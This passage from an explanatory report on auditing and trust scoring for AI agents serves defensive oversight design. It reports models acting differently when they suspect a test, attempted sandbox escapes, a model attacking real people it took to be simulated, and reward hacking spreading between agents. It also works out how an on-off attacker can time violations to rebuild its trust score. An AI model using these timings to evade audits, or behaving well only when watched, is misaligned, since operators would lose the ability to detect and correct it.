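A system that sends every audit to the agents with the lowest scores will never check an agent that evades the routine monitor, because violations the monitor misses don't lower the agent's score. Harrington's model fails in the same way if inspectors stop visiting the trusted group, because no plant ever leaves it. The operator therefore always needs to assign some audits without regard to scores or flags.

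If the operator audits each action with probability q, and an audit always recognises a violation, the probability that an agent goes undetected through k violations is (1 − q)^k. The table shows this probability for four audit rates. The last column could apply to the two-day agent if it misbehaved in one of every 100 actions.

| Share of actions audited at random | Violations for an even chance of a catch | Violations for a 95% chance of a catch | Chance that 50 violations all escape |
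|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 95% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 61% |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 8% |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 0.5% |

The operator's whole budget covers audits of 1 percent of actions. At that rate, an agent that commits 50 violations is more likely than not to finish undetected. An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 actions would take 100,000 actions on average to get caught, or about 40 days of continuous work. If the engineers use 40 of their reviews to approve irreversible actions, the audit rate for all other actions drops to 0.2 percent, and 50 violations among those actions would have about a 90 percent chance of all going undetected.

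Random audits are a poor way to stop a single disaster but are better at limiting losses that build up. At an audit rate of q, the operator can expect 1/q violations up to and including the first one caught. If each costs $500, a 1 percent rate means about $50,000 in losses. An operator who can afford to lose only $10,000 needs a rate of 5 percent, and one who can't accept even one violation needs to check every action of that kind before it runs.

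Random audits also show how much the routine monitor misses, which audits of flagged actions can't do. But a precise estimate takes many audits. If 50 random audits find no violations, the operator can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 5.8 percent of actions are violations, so a 5,000-action session could still contain nearly 300. About 300 clean audits would lower the limit to 1 percent. Few operators will do that many in one session, so it makes sense to pool results from all sessions that use the same model for similar work.

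Scattering audits across a session usually works better than auditing a single block of actions. If a hijacked agent takes 20 harmful actions in a row, 50 scattered audits have an 18 percent chance of hitting at least one of them, while auditing 50 consecutive actions has a 1.4 percent chance. The operator also has to choose which actions to audit unpredictably, because an agent that knows every hundredth action is checked can behave well on those.

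The experience of tax offices suggests that quicker audits are a poor way to stretch the budget. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that face-to-face audits in the United States generally made people report their taxes much more fully afterwards, while cheaper audits by mail sometimes made compliance worse. A plausible reason is that someone who passes a superficial check learns what the office doesn't look at. Quick audits of agents have another drawback, which is that tired reviewers miss more.

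### When the inspected party is an AI agent

Taxpayers and refineries have money to lose, but an AI agent may not care about penalties. If L is zero, cheating stops being worthwhile only when the audit probability reaches g / g, or 100 percent. No audit rate below 100 percent deters such an agent, so audits can only find its violations and limit the damage.

An operator that wants to deter violations should allocate audits so that every violation is equally unattractive, while one that wants to limit damage should audit where the probability of compromise times the harm an audit could prevent is highest. Suppose one agent has a 2 percent probability of being compromised and could destroy a database worth $100,000, while another has a 20 percent probability but could do only $1,000 of harm. The expected losses are $2,000 and $200, so to limit damage the operator should audit the first agent,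 even though it is more trusted. A rule that always audits the agent with the lowest trust score would make the wrong choice, particularly if the system has already taken away most of that agent's authority.

The inspection models also treat violators as separate individuals, but a company may run many copies of one model, which can help the auditor. If 100 copies each commit one violation and the operator audits 1 percent of their actions, the chance of catching any particular copy is 1 percent, but the chance of catching at least one is 63 percent. If the cause lies in the model, catching one copy is a reason to distrust them all. If the cause is a planted instruction, only the copies that read it are suspect. But copies that face the same opportunity may misbehave at the same moment, and then catching one comes too late to prevent the other violations.

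Models that suspect a test are a more immediate problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the accompanying technical report, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

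A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has looked for a link between the two using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

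In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That large a drop should worry an auditor. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was small and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

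If a compromised agent failed staged tests at those rates and an honest agent always passed, passing an announced test would lower the log-odds of compromise by 0.07, compared with 0.42 for an unannounced one. The operator should therefore give a pass on the announced test about a sixth as much credit.

Other results point the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models respond to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose substantially worsened them.

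A model can also mistake real life for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's belief that it is being watched to make it behave well.

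Random audits of real work avoid much of this difficulty. If the operator draws the sample after the agent has acted, the agent can't tell which actions will be audited. It may still guess that audits happen, but it can't limit its good behaviour to the audited actions. Staged tests lack this protection, so they should supplement random audits rather than replace them.

The auditor still has to recognise a violation in the record, and that may be getting harder too. 凤凰网 reports that in an AISI test with a simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45 percent of the escapes Mythos 5.2 attempted in the weakest setting, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and the test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated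 steps. Reading the agent's reasoning as well might help, but OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less of it when they have information about a monitor. If audits missed 45 percent of violations, the operator in the database example would need to audit 18 percent of actions instead of 10 to remove the incentive to cheat.

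## How trust should recover, and what a restart should erase

An audit that finds nothing wrong is a good reason to restore some of an agent's authority, but few systems wait for one. Most raise the agent's trust score after every unflagged action, and some let old flags expire. Trust can also recover when an operator learns that a flagged action was harmless. A restart can bypass all of these routes, because a new session often begins with a new score.

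### Four reasons to restore trust

Suppose a flag lowers the two-day agent's score from 0.80 to 0.56, and the agent then waits an hour for a test run to finish. An honest agent and a compromised one would look the same during that hour, so by Bayes' rule the odds of compromise shouldn't change. Time can reduce the risk indirectly, such as when a stolen password expires, but the operator can check whether it has expired.

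Discarding evidence after a fixed time can also help an attacker. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) deals with connected devices that rate one another. If requests are rare, the bad ratings an attacker has received expire before enough new ones replace them. The paper proposes always keeping a minimum number of ratings, however old. With one request every 300 seconds, attackers who alternated good and bad behaviour had trust scores about a quarter lower than under two earlier schemes.

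An hour of unflagged work is better evidence against compromise than an hour of waiting, but how much better depends on how careful a compromised agent would be. The two-day agent takes about 104 actions an hour. At the rates used earlier, 104 unflagged actions lower the log-odds of compromise by 22 if a compromised agent would draw flags on 20 percent of its actions, but by only 1.1 if it is careful and would draw them on 2 percent.

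Under AgentCap's rule, 79 routine file reads would be enough to restore an agent's right to send money. A few payments that a person approves one by one would be much better evidence that the agent can be trusted, because a compromised agent could have tried to misdirect each of them.

Passing the whole-session audit described earlier is even stronger evidence. It subtracts 4.55 from the log-odds, about as much as 450 unflagged actions would if the worry is a careful agent. But the audit covers only the actions up to that point, and someone could hijack the agent on the next action.

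An explanation removes the flag's weight instead of outweighing it. Suppose a flag multiplies the odds of compromise by 20, and the engineer then finds a message in which the user asked for the flagged deletion. If such a message exists for 90 percent of an honest agent's flags and 5 percent of a compromised agent's, finding it divides the odds by 18. Together, the flag and the message multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

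The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. If 95 percent of honest agents and 90 percent of compromised ones can give a plausible explanation, hearing one reduces the factor only from 20 to 19.

When an explanation clears the agent, the system should recalculate the score as if the flag had never happened. Under AgentCap's rule, an agent that has taken 40 normal actions since the flag would go from 0.71 to 0.87 at once. The system can only do this if it logs every change to the score instead of storing only the current number.

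### How fast old evidence should fade

A forgetting factor makes recent conduct count for more than old conduct. In *LTMS*, a trust system for medical sensors worn on the body or implanted in it, Hajar, Al-Kadri and Kalutarage (2020) give the usual formula for Beta scores. At each step, the system multiplies both totals by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then adds the new evidence:

α' = λα + s

β' = λβ + u

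Here s and u are the numbers of good and bad acts in that step. An act from one step ago has weight λ, one from two steps ago has weight λ², and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is the effective memory. At λ = 0.99, the totals never hold more than 100 acts' worth of evidence, however long the agent works.

| Forgetting factor | Effective memory | Time for the two-day agent | Flags in a row to take a spotless score below 0.3 | Actions for a flag to lose half its weight |
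|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 actions | 3 minutes | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 actions | 6 minutes | 12 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 actions | 58 minutes | 120 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 actions | 9.6 hours | 1,204 | 693 |

Without forgetting, an agent with 1,000 good acts needed 2,335 flags in a row before its trust fell below 0.3. A forgetting factor of 0.99 cuts that to 120, which greatly reduces the problem of stored credit. But forgetting also reduces the weight of bad conduct. At 0.9, a flag loses half its weight in about four minutes. Hajar and colleagues note this trade-off and report that 0.8 and 0.9 are common choices. In their formula, however, a step is a unit of time that may contain many observations, so a designer who applies 0.9 to every action gets a much shorter memory.

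This formula doesn't restore trust just because time passes. If an agent does nothing, both totals shrink by the same proportion and the score stays the same. For example, an agent with totals of 10 and 1 has a score of 0.91. After 69 idle steps at λ = 0.99, its totals are about 5 and 0.5 and its score is still 0.91, but a flag would now lower it to 0.77 instead of 0.83. If the designer fades only the evidence and keeps the two starting 1s, an idle agent's score drifts towards 0.5, the score of a new agent. Both approaches are defensible because old evidence becomes less relevant, whereas a rule that lets an idle agent drift up to full trust treats missing evidence as good conduct.

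Some designs remember bad conduct for longer than good conduct. *Securing Software-Defined WSNs Communication via Trust Management* (Bin-Yahya, Alhussein and Shen, 2022) gives past bad behaviour extra weight when evaluating the next period. A simple version would use a forgetting factor of 0.9 for good acts and 0.99 for bad ones. Trust then averages about 0.91 for an honest agent with a 1 percent false alarm rate, and about 0.29 for a compromised agent with flags on 20 percent of its actions. Because bad acts stay in memory ten times as long as good ones, a penalty factor of 10 would give the same long-run averages, so the objection about counting a flag twice applies here too.

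### The case for forgiving mistakes

Economists have studied how to punish misconduct when the evidence of it is unreliable. In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, the members of a cartel agree to limit production but can't see one another's output. They see only the market price, which may fall because a member has cheated or because demand is weak. When the price falls below a set level, they all produce more for a fixed time and then return to the agreed limits. No firm in the model ever cheats, so these price wars follow only from weak demand, but they are needed because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences.

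Permanently revoking an honest agent's authority after a flag would throw away all the later value of that authority, just as a permanent price war would throw away all the later profits of an honest cartel. Suppose the two-day agent loses its authority for T actions after each flag, and flags during this pause don't extend it. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an honest agent gets about 100 actions between pauses, so it has full authority for a share 100/(100 + T) of a long session. With a pause of ten actions, that share is 91 percent. If the first flag ends its authority permanently, it has full authority for about 100 of its 5,000 actions, or 2 percent.

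Long pauses also deter less than they seem to. Suppose an adversarial agent values full authority at 1 unit per action, and misbehaving raises the chance of a flag from 1 to 20 percent. The agent loses T/(1 + 0.01T) units from a pause of T actions, which is less than T because false alarms would have interrupted its authority anyway. Even if it lost authority permanently, it would lose only 100 units. Because misbehaving adds 19 percentage points to the chance of a flag, the threat of permanent loss can deter a gain of at most 19 units. A pause of 112 actions is enough to deter a gain of 10 units. If the agent is careful and misbehaving raises the chance of a flag only to 2 percent, no pause can deter a gain above 1 unit.

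Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod studied mistakes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 1995. Each of the two players in this game does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate throughout. Tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, does badly when players make mistakes, because one accidental defection sets off a string of retaliation. Wu and Axelrod found that a generous version, which lets some defections go unpunished, did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. A contrite version, which accepts retaliation for its own accidental defections without retaliating in turn, did even better against players that had adapted.

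A monitor's mistake can set off a similar chain of penalties. If it wrongly blocks an upload, an honest agent may try again, and the monitor flags the retry too. An operator who finds that the first block was a mistake should therefore also cancel the penalties for the retries. Generosity, which here means leaving some violations unpunished at random, is harder to apply to monitoring. Ignoring one in ten skipped tests does little harm, but no operator would ignore one in ten stolen passwords.

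The games also assume that both sides gain from cooperating, which may not be true of a hijacked agent. They support forgiving honest agents and adversarial ones that value their future authority. The best evidence for forgiving agents in general is Li and colleagues' comparison of DynaTrust with a zero-tolerance rule. The zero-tolerance rule blocked slightly more attacks but left many more ordinary tasks unfinished.

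### Attacks that look like errors

Attackers can exploit forgiveness meant for honest mistakes. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes this problem in networks where users' computers pass pieces of a stream to one another. A bad connection can damage a piece that an honest user sends, so trust systems tolerate some damaged pieces, and a malicious user can deliberately send bad pieces within that limit.

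Trust systems for wireless sensors have the same difficulty. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2012) argue in *Predictability Trust for Wireless Sensor Networks* that these systems need a redemption scheme, a set way for a sensor to regain trust, because unreliable radio links otherwise cause false alarms. But existing schemes couldn't distinguish a sensor with temporary errors from an attacker that alternates between good and bad behaviour.

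In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) developed a redemption scheme to distinguish temporary errors from disguised attacks. It relies on predictability trust, which concerns how well a sensor's record predicts its conduct. A faulty radio link should cause failures however much trust the sensor has, while an attacker may wait until its trust has recovered to attack again. Chae and colleagues analysed the scheme mathematically and simulated it in a wireless sensor network, and report that it can tell the two apart. *Dynamic distributed trust management scheme for the Internet of Things* (Hamdani, Khan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method of this type that tracks good and bad behaviour in two separate windows of varying length.

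Hamdani and colleagues object that this approach fails to identify a malicious sensor that behaves well overall. They were proposing a rival scheme, but their objection matters for AI agents. An agent that copies a customer database once in 5,000 actions behaves well 99.98 percent of the time, and a single theft has no pattern to detect.

An operator of AI agents can often check the cause of an error directly. If an agent says it contacted an unfamiliar server because the usual one was down, the operator can look in the usual server's log to see whether it was. Such checks take more work than comparing windows of good and bad conduct, but they can establish the cause after one event.

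### What a cleared agent still knows

Suppose that at action 2,000 the two-day agent opens a file containing the password to the live database. The monitor flags this, and an audit finds that the agent opened the wrong file while looking for a configuration setting. The audit removes the doubt about how the agent is inclined to act, so the agent's score should go back up.

The agent still has the password. If it reads a planted instruction at action 3,000, the attacker can use the password too. This second kind of risk, exposure, depends on what the agent could do or reveal if it went wrong, so good conduct doesn't reduce it.

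If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised and could do $1,000 of damage, the expected loss is $1. If the agent then gains access to a $100,000 database, the expected loss rises to $100, even though the agent is as trustworthy as before.

If the operator keeps the trust score low because an agent has read a password, an honest agent is penalized for an innocent mistake, and the restriction lifts after 79 clean actions even though the agent still has the password. Keeping a separate list of the secrets an agent has read avoids both problems. The operator should remove a secret from the list only after dealing with the exposure, for example by changing the password. Deleting the agent's memory is enough only if the agent hasn't copied the secret into a file or a message.

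The same list could include untrusted text the agent has read. An agent that has just summarised fifty unknown web pages is more likely to be carrying a planted instruction than one that has read only the company's own code, even if the monitor has flagged neither.

### Restarting an agent

A restart can raise an agent's trust faster than any recovery rule. When DynaTrust replaces an isolated agent, it deletes the old agent's memory and gives the replacement the same role and abilities, but a clean trust record. Every agent in the system starts with a score of 1. In Li and colleagues' 100-turn example, the replacement took over at turn 69 and had a score of about 0.95 by turns 70 to 72. It correctly blocked a new attack at turn 89.

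That result is encouraging, but the experiment favoured restarts. The researchers chose which agents would turn malicious and used a separate model to generate the attacks, so there was no reason for a replacement to inherit the problem. The term "sleeper agent" comes from research on models with a hidden trigger trained into them. A copy of such a model has the same trigger, and clearing its memory doesn't remove it. If the copy started with full trust, the attacker could get another 69 turns.

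The right starting score therefore depends on what caused the trouble.

| Cause of the misbehaviour | Effect of clearing the memory | Starting trust for the new session |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text that is only in the agent's memory | Removes it | Same as any new agent |
| Planted text in a file that the new session will read | Removes it until the agent reads the file again | Low until someone deletes the text |
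| Confusion after a long run | Removes it | Same as any new agent |
| A tendency of the model | None | No higher than before the restart |

Often nobody knows the cause of a suspected compromise. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an agent is compromised, and if it is, a 60 percent chance that the cause is text in its memory and a 40 percent chance that it is the model. A restart that clears the memory leaves the model unchanged, so the probability of compromise is still 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. Starting the new session at the usual base rate of 1 in 1,000 would understate the risk by a factor of 200.

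Experiments on cheating give some idea of how much a restart removes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code that targeted the test. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

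Vaid showed some agents a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, then gave them a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to look at. On the new problem, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39 percent of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32 percent if it had not. Restarting therefore removed most of the effect of seeing a cheat, but it did not reduce the 32 percent rate found without that exposure.

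Clearing the conversation may not be enough, because a restarted coding agent usually finds its predecessor's code still in the project. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a cheat that had been accepted, presented as their own earlier attempt at the same problem, and 72 of 84 cheated.

### Cheap new identities

If a new session starts with more trust than a flagged one has left, a restart cancels the penalty. An AgentCap agent can skip the 45 minutes of normal work it needs to recover trust after an anomaly, because a new session starts at 0.80. An impatient user might discover this by accident and restart the agent after every flag.

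Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the same problem for online communities in 2001. When people can change their names for free, a bad reputation does little to deter them because they can return as newcomers. Communities can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers until they prove themselves, but this penalizes honest newcomers for what others have done. Friedman and Resnick showed that this penalty is hard to avoid while names are free. They suggested charging entry fees or issuing names that each person can obtain only once.

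Distrusting every new session would work poorly for AI agents, because most sessions are short. If AgentCap started agents at 0.5, they would need 92 normal actions, or about 53 minutes, to reach 0.80. An agent that finishes its job in 60 actions would never reach that level. Hamdani and colleagues start every device at zero because nothing is known about it, which is more reasonable for a sensor that stays in place for years.

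Unlike an online community, an operator creates the agents itself and can decide what counts as the same agent. Bin-Yahya and colleagues assume that every sensor has one unique, legal identity and that other defences stop it from taking a second. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is to attach the record to what survives a restart, such as the model, the project folder and the user's account. A flag raised in the morning then still counts in the afternoon if the same model is working on the same files.

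A helper agent should start with no more trust than the agent that launched it. Otherwise, a restricted agent could launch a fully trusted helper and delegate whatever it is no longer allowed to do itself.

### When one copy's record should count against others

Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of one model, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that makes it cheat in 30 percent of sessions. Without the flaw, it cheats in 0.1 percent. If a random audit finds that one copy cheated, the probability that the model is flawed rises to 75 percent, and the chance that any other copy cheats in a given session rises from 0.4 to about 23 percent. Ten clean audits of other sessions would then lower the probability of a flaw to 8 percent, so pooling evidence across copies can restore trust as well as reduce it.

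The operator should pool confirmed violations rather than raw flags. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 100 copies that each take one action will produce about one false alarm in total. If all the copies shared every flag but earned credit only for their own work, AgentCap's rule would put all of them in the sandbox within a few minutes.

Contact between agents is another reason to pool evidence, and Vaid's results suggest that contact can matter more than sharing a model. The agents in these experiments all ran on the same model. When teams shared a record of submitted code, 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The shared-record results are better evidence of cause than the network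 figures, because Vaid planted the records and so controlled which agents saw the cheat.

After a confirmed violation, an operator should first lower its trust in the agents that have read the offender's work, because catching the offender doesn't undo that exposure. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. A note saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, so most agents still cheated.

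Early warnings worked better. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent did if it had. A monitor that lets suspect work into a shared record and audits it the next day may therefore act too late to protect the other agents. Holding the work back until the audit is finished would keep them from seeing it unaudited, but it would also slow down an honest team.

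How far distrust should spread depends on the model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so Opus 5.5 may still follow other kinds of bad examples. But because the models differ so much, a fixed rule, such as halving the trust of every agent that has read a violator's work, would be too harsh on some and too lenient on others.

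## Misbehaving again each time trust has recovered

A rule that lets an honest agent win back trust after a false alarm also lets an adversarial agent misbehave, rebuild its trust score through good conduct, and then misbehave again. Researchers call this an on-off attack.

### How often an agent can misbehave

Under AgentCap's default settings, a flagged fraudulent payment lowers an agent's trust score from 0.80, the score it needs to send money, to 0.56. After 79 normal actions, the score is back to 0.80 and the agent can make another fraudulent payment. It can misbehave this way once in every 80 actions, or 125 times in 10,000. Its own misbehaviour never lowers its score below 0.56, which is well above the sandbox threshold of 0.3.

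For any threshold t, penalty d and recovery rate r, the number of normal actions needed between violations is:

n = ln[(1 − t) / (1 − t(1 − d))] / ln(1 − r)

An obvious response is to slow the recovery. The table shows how a slower recovery would affect the attacker and an honest agent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, with the threshold kept at 0.80 and the penalty at 0.3.

| Recovery rate | Normal actions between violations | Violations in 10,000 actions | Honest agent's average score |
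|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 589 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 79 | 125 | 0.77 |
| 0.005 | 158 | 63 | 0.62 |
| 0.001 | 789 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 7,885 | 2 | 0.03 |

Slower recovery makes the attack rarer but doesn't end it, and it also penalizes the honest agent. At a recovery rate of 0.001, the attacker still commits 13 violations, while the honest agent's average trust is below the sandbox threshold.

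These figures assume that the monitor flags every violation. If it flags only 20 percent of them, the agent can keep misbehaving until it is flagged, which takes five violations on average, and only then needs to behave. This allows roughly 600 violations in 10,000 actions. An agent that doesn't need to send money, and only wants to stay out of the sandbox, needs only 21 normal actions between violations, as calculated earlier.

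The agent can time the attack without seeing its score, because it can infer from its permissions whether the score has recovered. Testing those permissions is risky under AgentCap, where Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count a refused request as another anomaly. A cautious agent could instead wait longer than it needs to. With 150 normal actions between violations, it would still commit 67 violations in 10,000 actions.

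### Why the usual rules allow it indefinitely

In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White proved that several standard trust models have this weakness whatever their settings. Their attacker, the con-man, cooperates until trust in it reaches a threshold it has chosen, cheats once, and starts again. They had online trade in mind, and their earlier paper *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* gives the example of an eBay seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month and keeps a rating above 90 percent.

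The proof is easiest to follow for a model that Bin Yu and Munindar Singh published in 2000. It resembles AgentCap's rule, but its scores run from −1 to 1. Each good act multiplies the gap between the score and 1 by (1 − r). When trust is high, each violation divides that gap by (1 − d). To get back to where it was, the con-man needs n good acts, where (1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − d, so:

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − r)

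This formula does not depend on how often the con-man has cheated before, so the hundredth violation takes no more good acts to repair than the first. Salehi-Abari and White's longer report, *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, shows that the formula also holds when a violation pushes the score below zero.

Under Beta scoring, an agent whose score is exactly T has T / (1 − T) good acts in its totals for every bad one. Adding one bad act and T / (1 − T) good ones therefore leaves the score unchanged. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent needs four good acts after each violation to return to the threshold.

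| Trust model | Good acts per violation at a threshold of 0.8 | Must the con-man know the settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Singh, r = 0.1, d = 0.2 | 3 | Yes |
| Yu and Singh, r = 0.025, d = 0.35 | 18 | Yes |
| Regret, an average that favours recent ratings | 9 | No |
| FIRE, an average in which old ratings fade exponentially | 5 to 8, depending on how fast they fade | Yes |
| Beta totals | 4 | No |

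Salehi-Abari and White confirmed the results in simulations with one con-man and one agent that used each model in turn. As the last column shows, keeping the settings secret would not prevent the attack against Regret and Beta totals, because the con-man only has to choose the level of trust it wants and can calculate the rest from that.

A penalty factor multiplies the number of good acts the con-man needs for each violation. With a factor of 10, it needs 40 to stay at 0.8 under Beta totals. But it may not need to stay that high, because DynaTrust isolates an agent only when its score drops below 0.3. If DynaTrust used a penalty factor of 10, an agent could alternate five good acts with one attack indefinitely, and its score would never fall below one third.

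*To trust or not to trust* (2025) is more optimistic about what it calls trust camouflage, in which an attacker builds up trust before sending harmful messages to other agents. It argues that a check on each message filters out harmful content, and that violations add up in the sender's record, which exposes the attacker once it deviates. The check is a good safeguard if it works. But if later good conduct can cancel a violation in the record, an attacker that behaves well between attacks won't accumulate enough violations to stand out.

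### Making each recovery harder

Salehi-Abari and White's own remedy, AER, changes the settings after every violation. They explain it with two bakers who buy flour from the same dishonest miller. Carol orders 50 kilograms a day and doubles her order after ten good deliveries. The miller then sends a bad batch, Carol goes back to 50 kilograms, and the cycle repeats for as long as the miller likes. After a bad batch, Alice cuts her order to 40 kilograms and requires twice as many good deliveries before she raises it. She cuts the order further each time the miller cheats, and after five cycles she cancels the contract.

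In the 2010 version, AER uses Yu and Singh's rule but updates the recovery rate and the penalty whenever the agent commits a violation:

r' = r(1 − d)

d' = d + γ(1 − d)

The recovery rate shrinks towards 0 and the penalty grows towards 1. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly they change.

The settings don't change again until the next violation, so the formula for Yu and Singh's model still gives n, the number of good acts the con-man needs to recover. A larger d makes the numerator larger in magnitude, and a smaller r makes the denominator smaller. Both changes raise n, so it grows with every cycle, without limit. A con-man that keeps the same cycle length will eventually fail to recover trust.

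The next table applies the formulas to one of the settings Salehi-Abari and White simulated, with r starting at 0.1, d at 0.2 and γ at 0.1.

| Violation | Penalty d | Recovery rate r | Good acts to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.28 | 0.080 | 4 |
| 2nd | 0.35 | 0.058 | 8 |
| 3rd | 0.42 | 0.037 | 15 |
| 5th | 0.53 | 0.011 | 66 |
| 7th | 0.62 | 0.0023 | 419 |
| 9th | 0.69 | 0.0003 | 3,874 |

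In 10,000 actions, the con-man commits ten violations under AER. With the same starting settings but no hardening, it needs only three good acts between violations and commits 2,500.

Exploitation is still possible under AER. Salehi-Abari and White also prove that AER is forgiving, meaning that some finite number of good acts always restores trust. A con-man willing to lengthen its cycles can therefore keep cheating, but at a rate that falls towards zero. In a session of fixed length, that is nearly as good as stopping the cheating.

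A more serious weakness is that the proof assumes the con-man cheats as soon as its score reaches the threshold. A patient con-man could keep behaving well and raise its score further first. With r at 0.1, a hundred good acts take the score from 0 to 0.99997. A violation multiplies the gap between the score and 1 instead of cutting the score by a set fraction, so it has almost no effect when the gap is that small. The con-man could then commit ten violations in a row, with AER hardening after each one, and still have a score of 0.92.

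AgentCap's rule doesn't have this flaw, because a flag always removes a fixed fraction of the score. Combining it with AER's hardening, again with γ at 0.1, limits an on-off attacker that starts at 0.80 to six violations in total, compared with 125 in 10,000 actions under the default rule. The attacker needs 130 normal actions to return to 0.80 after its first violation, 228 after the second, and 2,061 after the fifth. The sixth violation takes its score from 0.80 to just under 0.3 and puts it in the sandbox.

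### What hardening does to an honest agent

False alarms also lower an honest agent's score. Under the combined rule, an honest agent with a false alarm every 100 actions is sandboxed at the fourth one, after 400 actions. For the two-day agent, that is less than four hours. If the false alarm rate is 0.4 percent, the agent is sandboxed after 1,250 actions, or 12 hours. At 0.1 percent, it completes all 5,000 actions without being sandboxed, but its score is 0.35 after the fifth false alarm.

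Hardening makes a tolerable false alarm rate intolerable because its effects never wear off. The original 2009 version of AER is slightly gentler, because each good act closes a fraction (1 − d) of the gap between the recovery rate and its starting value. But the penalty d never comes down, and a high penalty makes that fraction tiny. Salehi-Abari and White ran this version for 400 interactions against con-men that cheated after every 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 good acts. All of them ended with low trust, although the rule took longer to catch those with longer cycles. When d started at 0.5, the con-man with a cycle of 20 ended with d at 0.999. If it then reformed, it would need about 650 good acts to regain half of its lost recovery rate.

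For a con-man, that is the intended result. An honest agent with the same number of false alarms would get the same treatment.

An operator can avoid most of this harm by hardening the rule only after an audit has confirmed a violation. The on-off attack depends on nobody finding out what caused the flags. If a third of the attacker's flags mark real violations and audits reliably detect them, auditing ten flags gives a 98 percent chance of confirming at least one violation. An honest agent would pass all ten audits. This is a good use for some of the 50 audits available for the two-day agent. After a confirmed fraudulent payment, there is little reason to let the agent rebuild its score.

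### Reacting to changes in conduct

Two other defences look at how an agent's conduct changes over time. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, designed theirs in 2005 for networks in which strangers' computers deal directly with one another. It divides time into periods and calculates trust from three quantities. R is the average rating in the current period, H is a weighted average of earlier periods, and D = R − H shows whether conduct is improving or getting worse:

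trust = αR + βH + γD

The weight γ takes a smaller value, γ₁, when conduct is improving and a larger one, γ₂, when it is getting worse. In one simulation, Srivatsa and colleagues set α to 0.1, β to 0.9, γ₁ to 0.05 and γ₂ to 0.2. With these values, trust in an agent with a perfect history falls from 1 to 0.7 after a whole period of bad behavior, while trust in an agent with an entirely bad history rises from 0 to only 0.15 after a whole period of good behavior.

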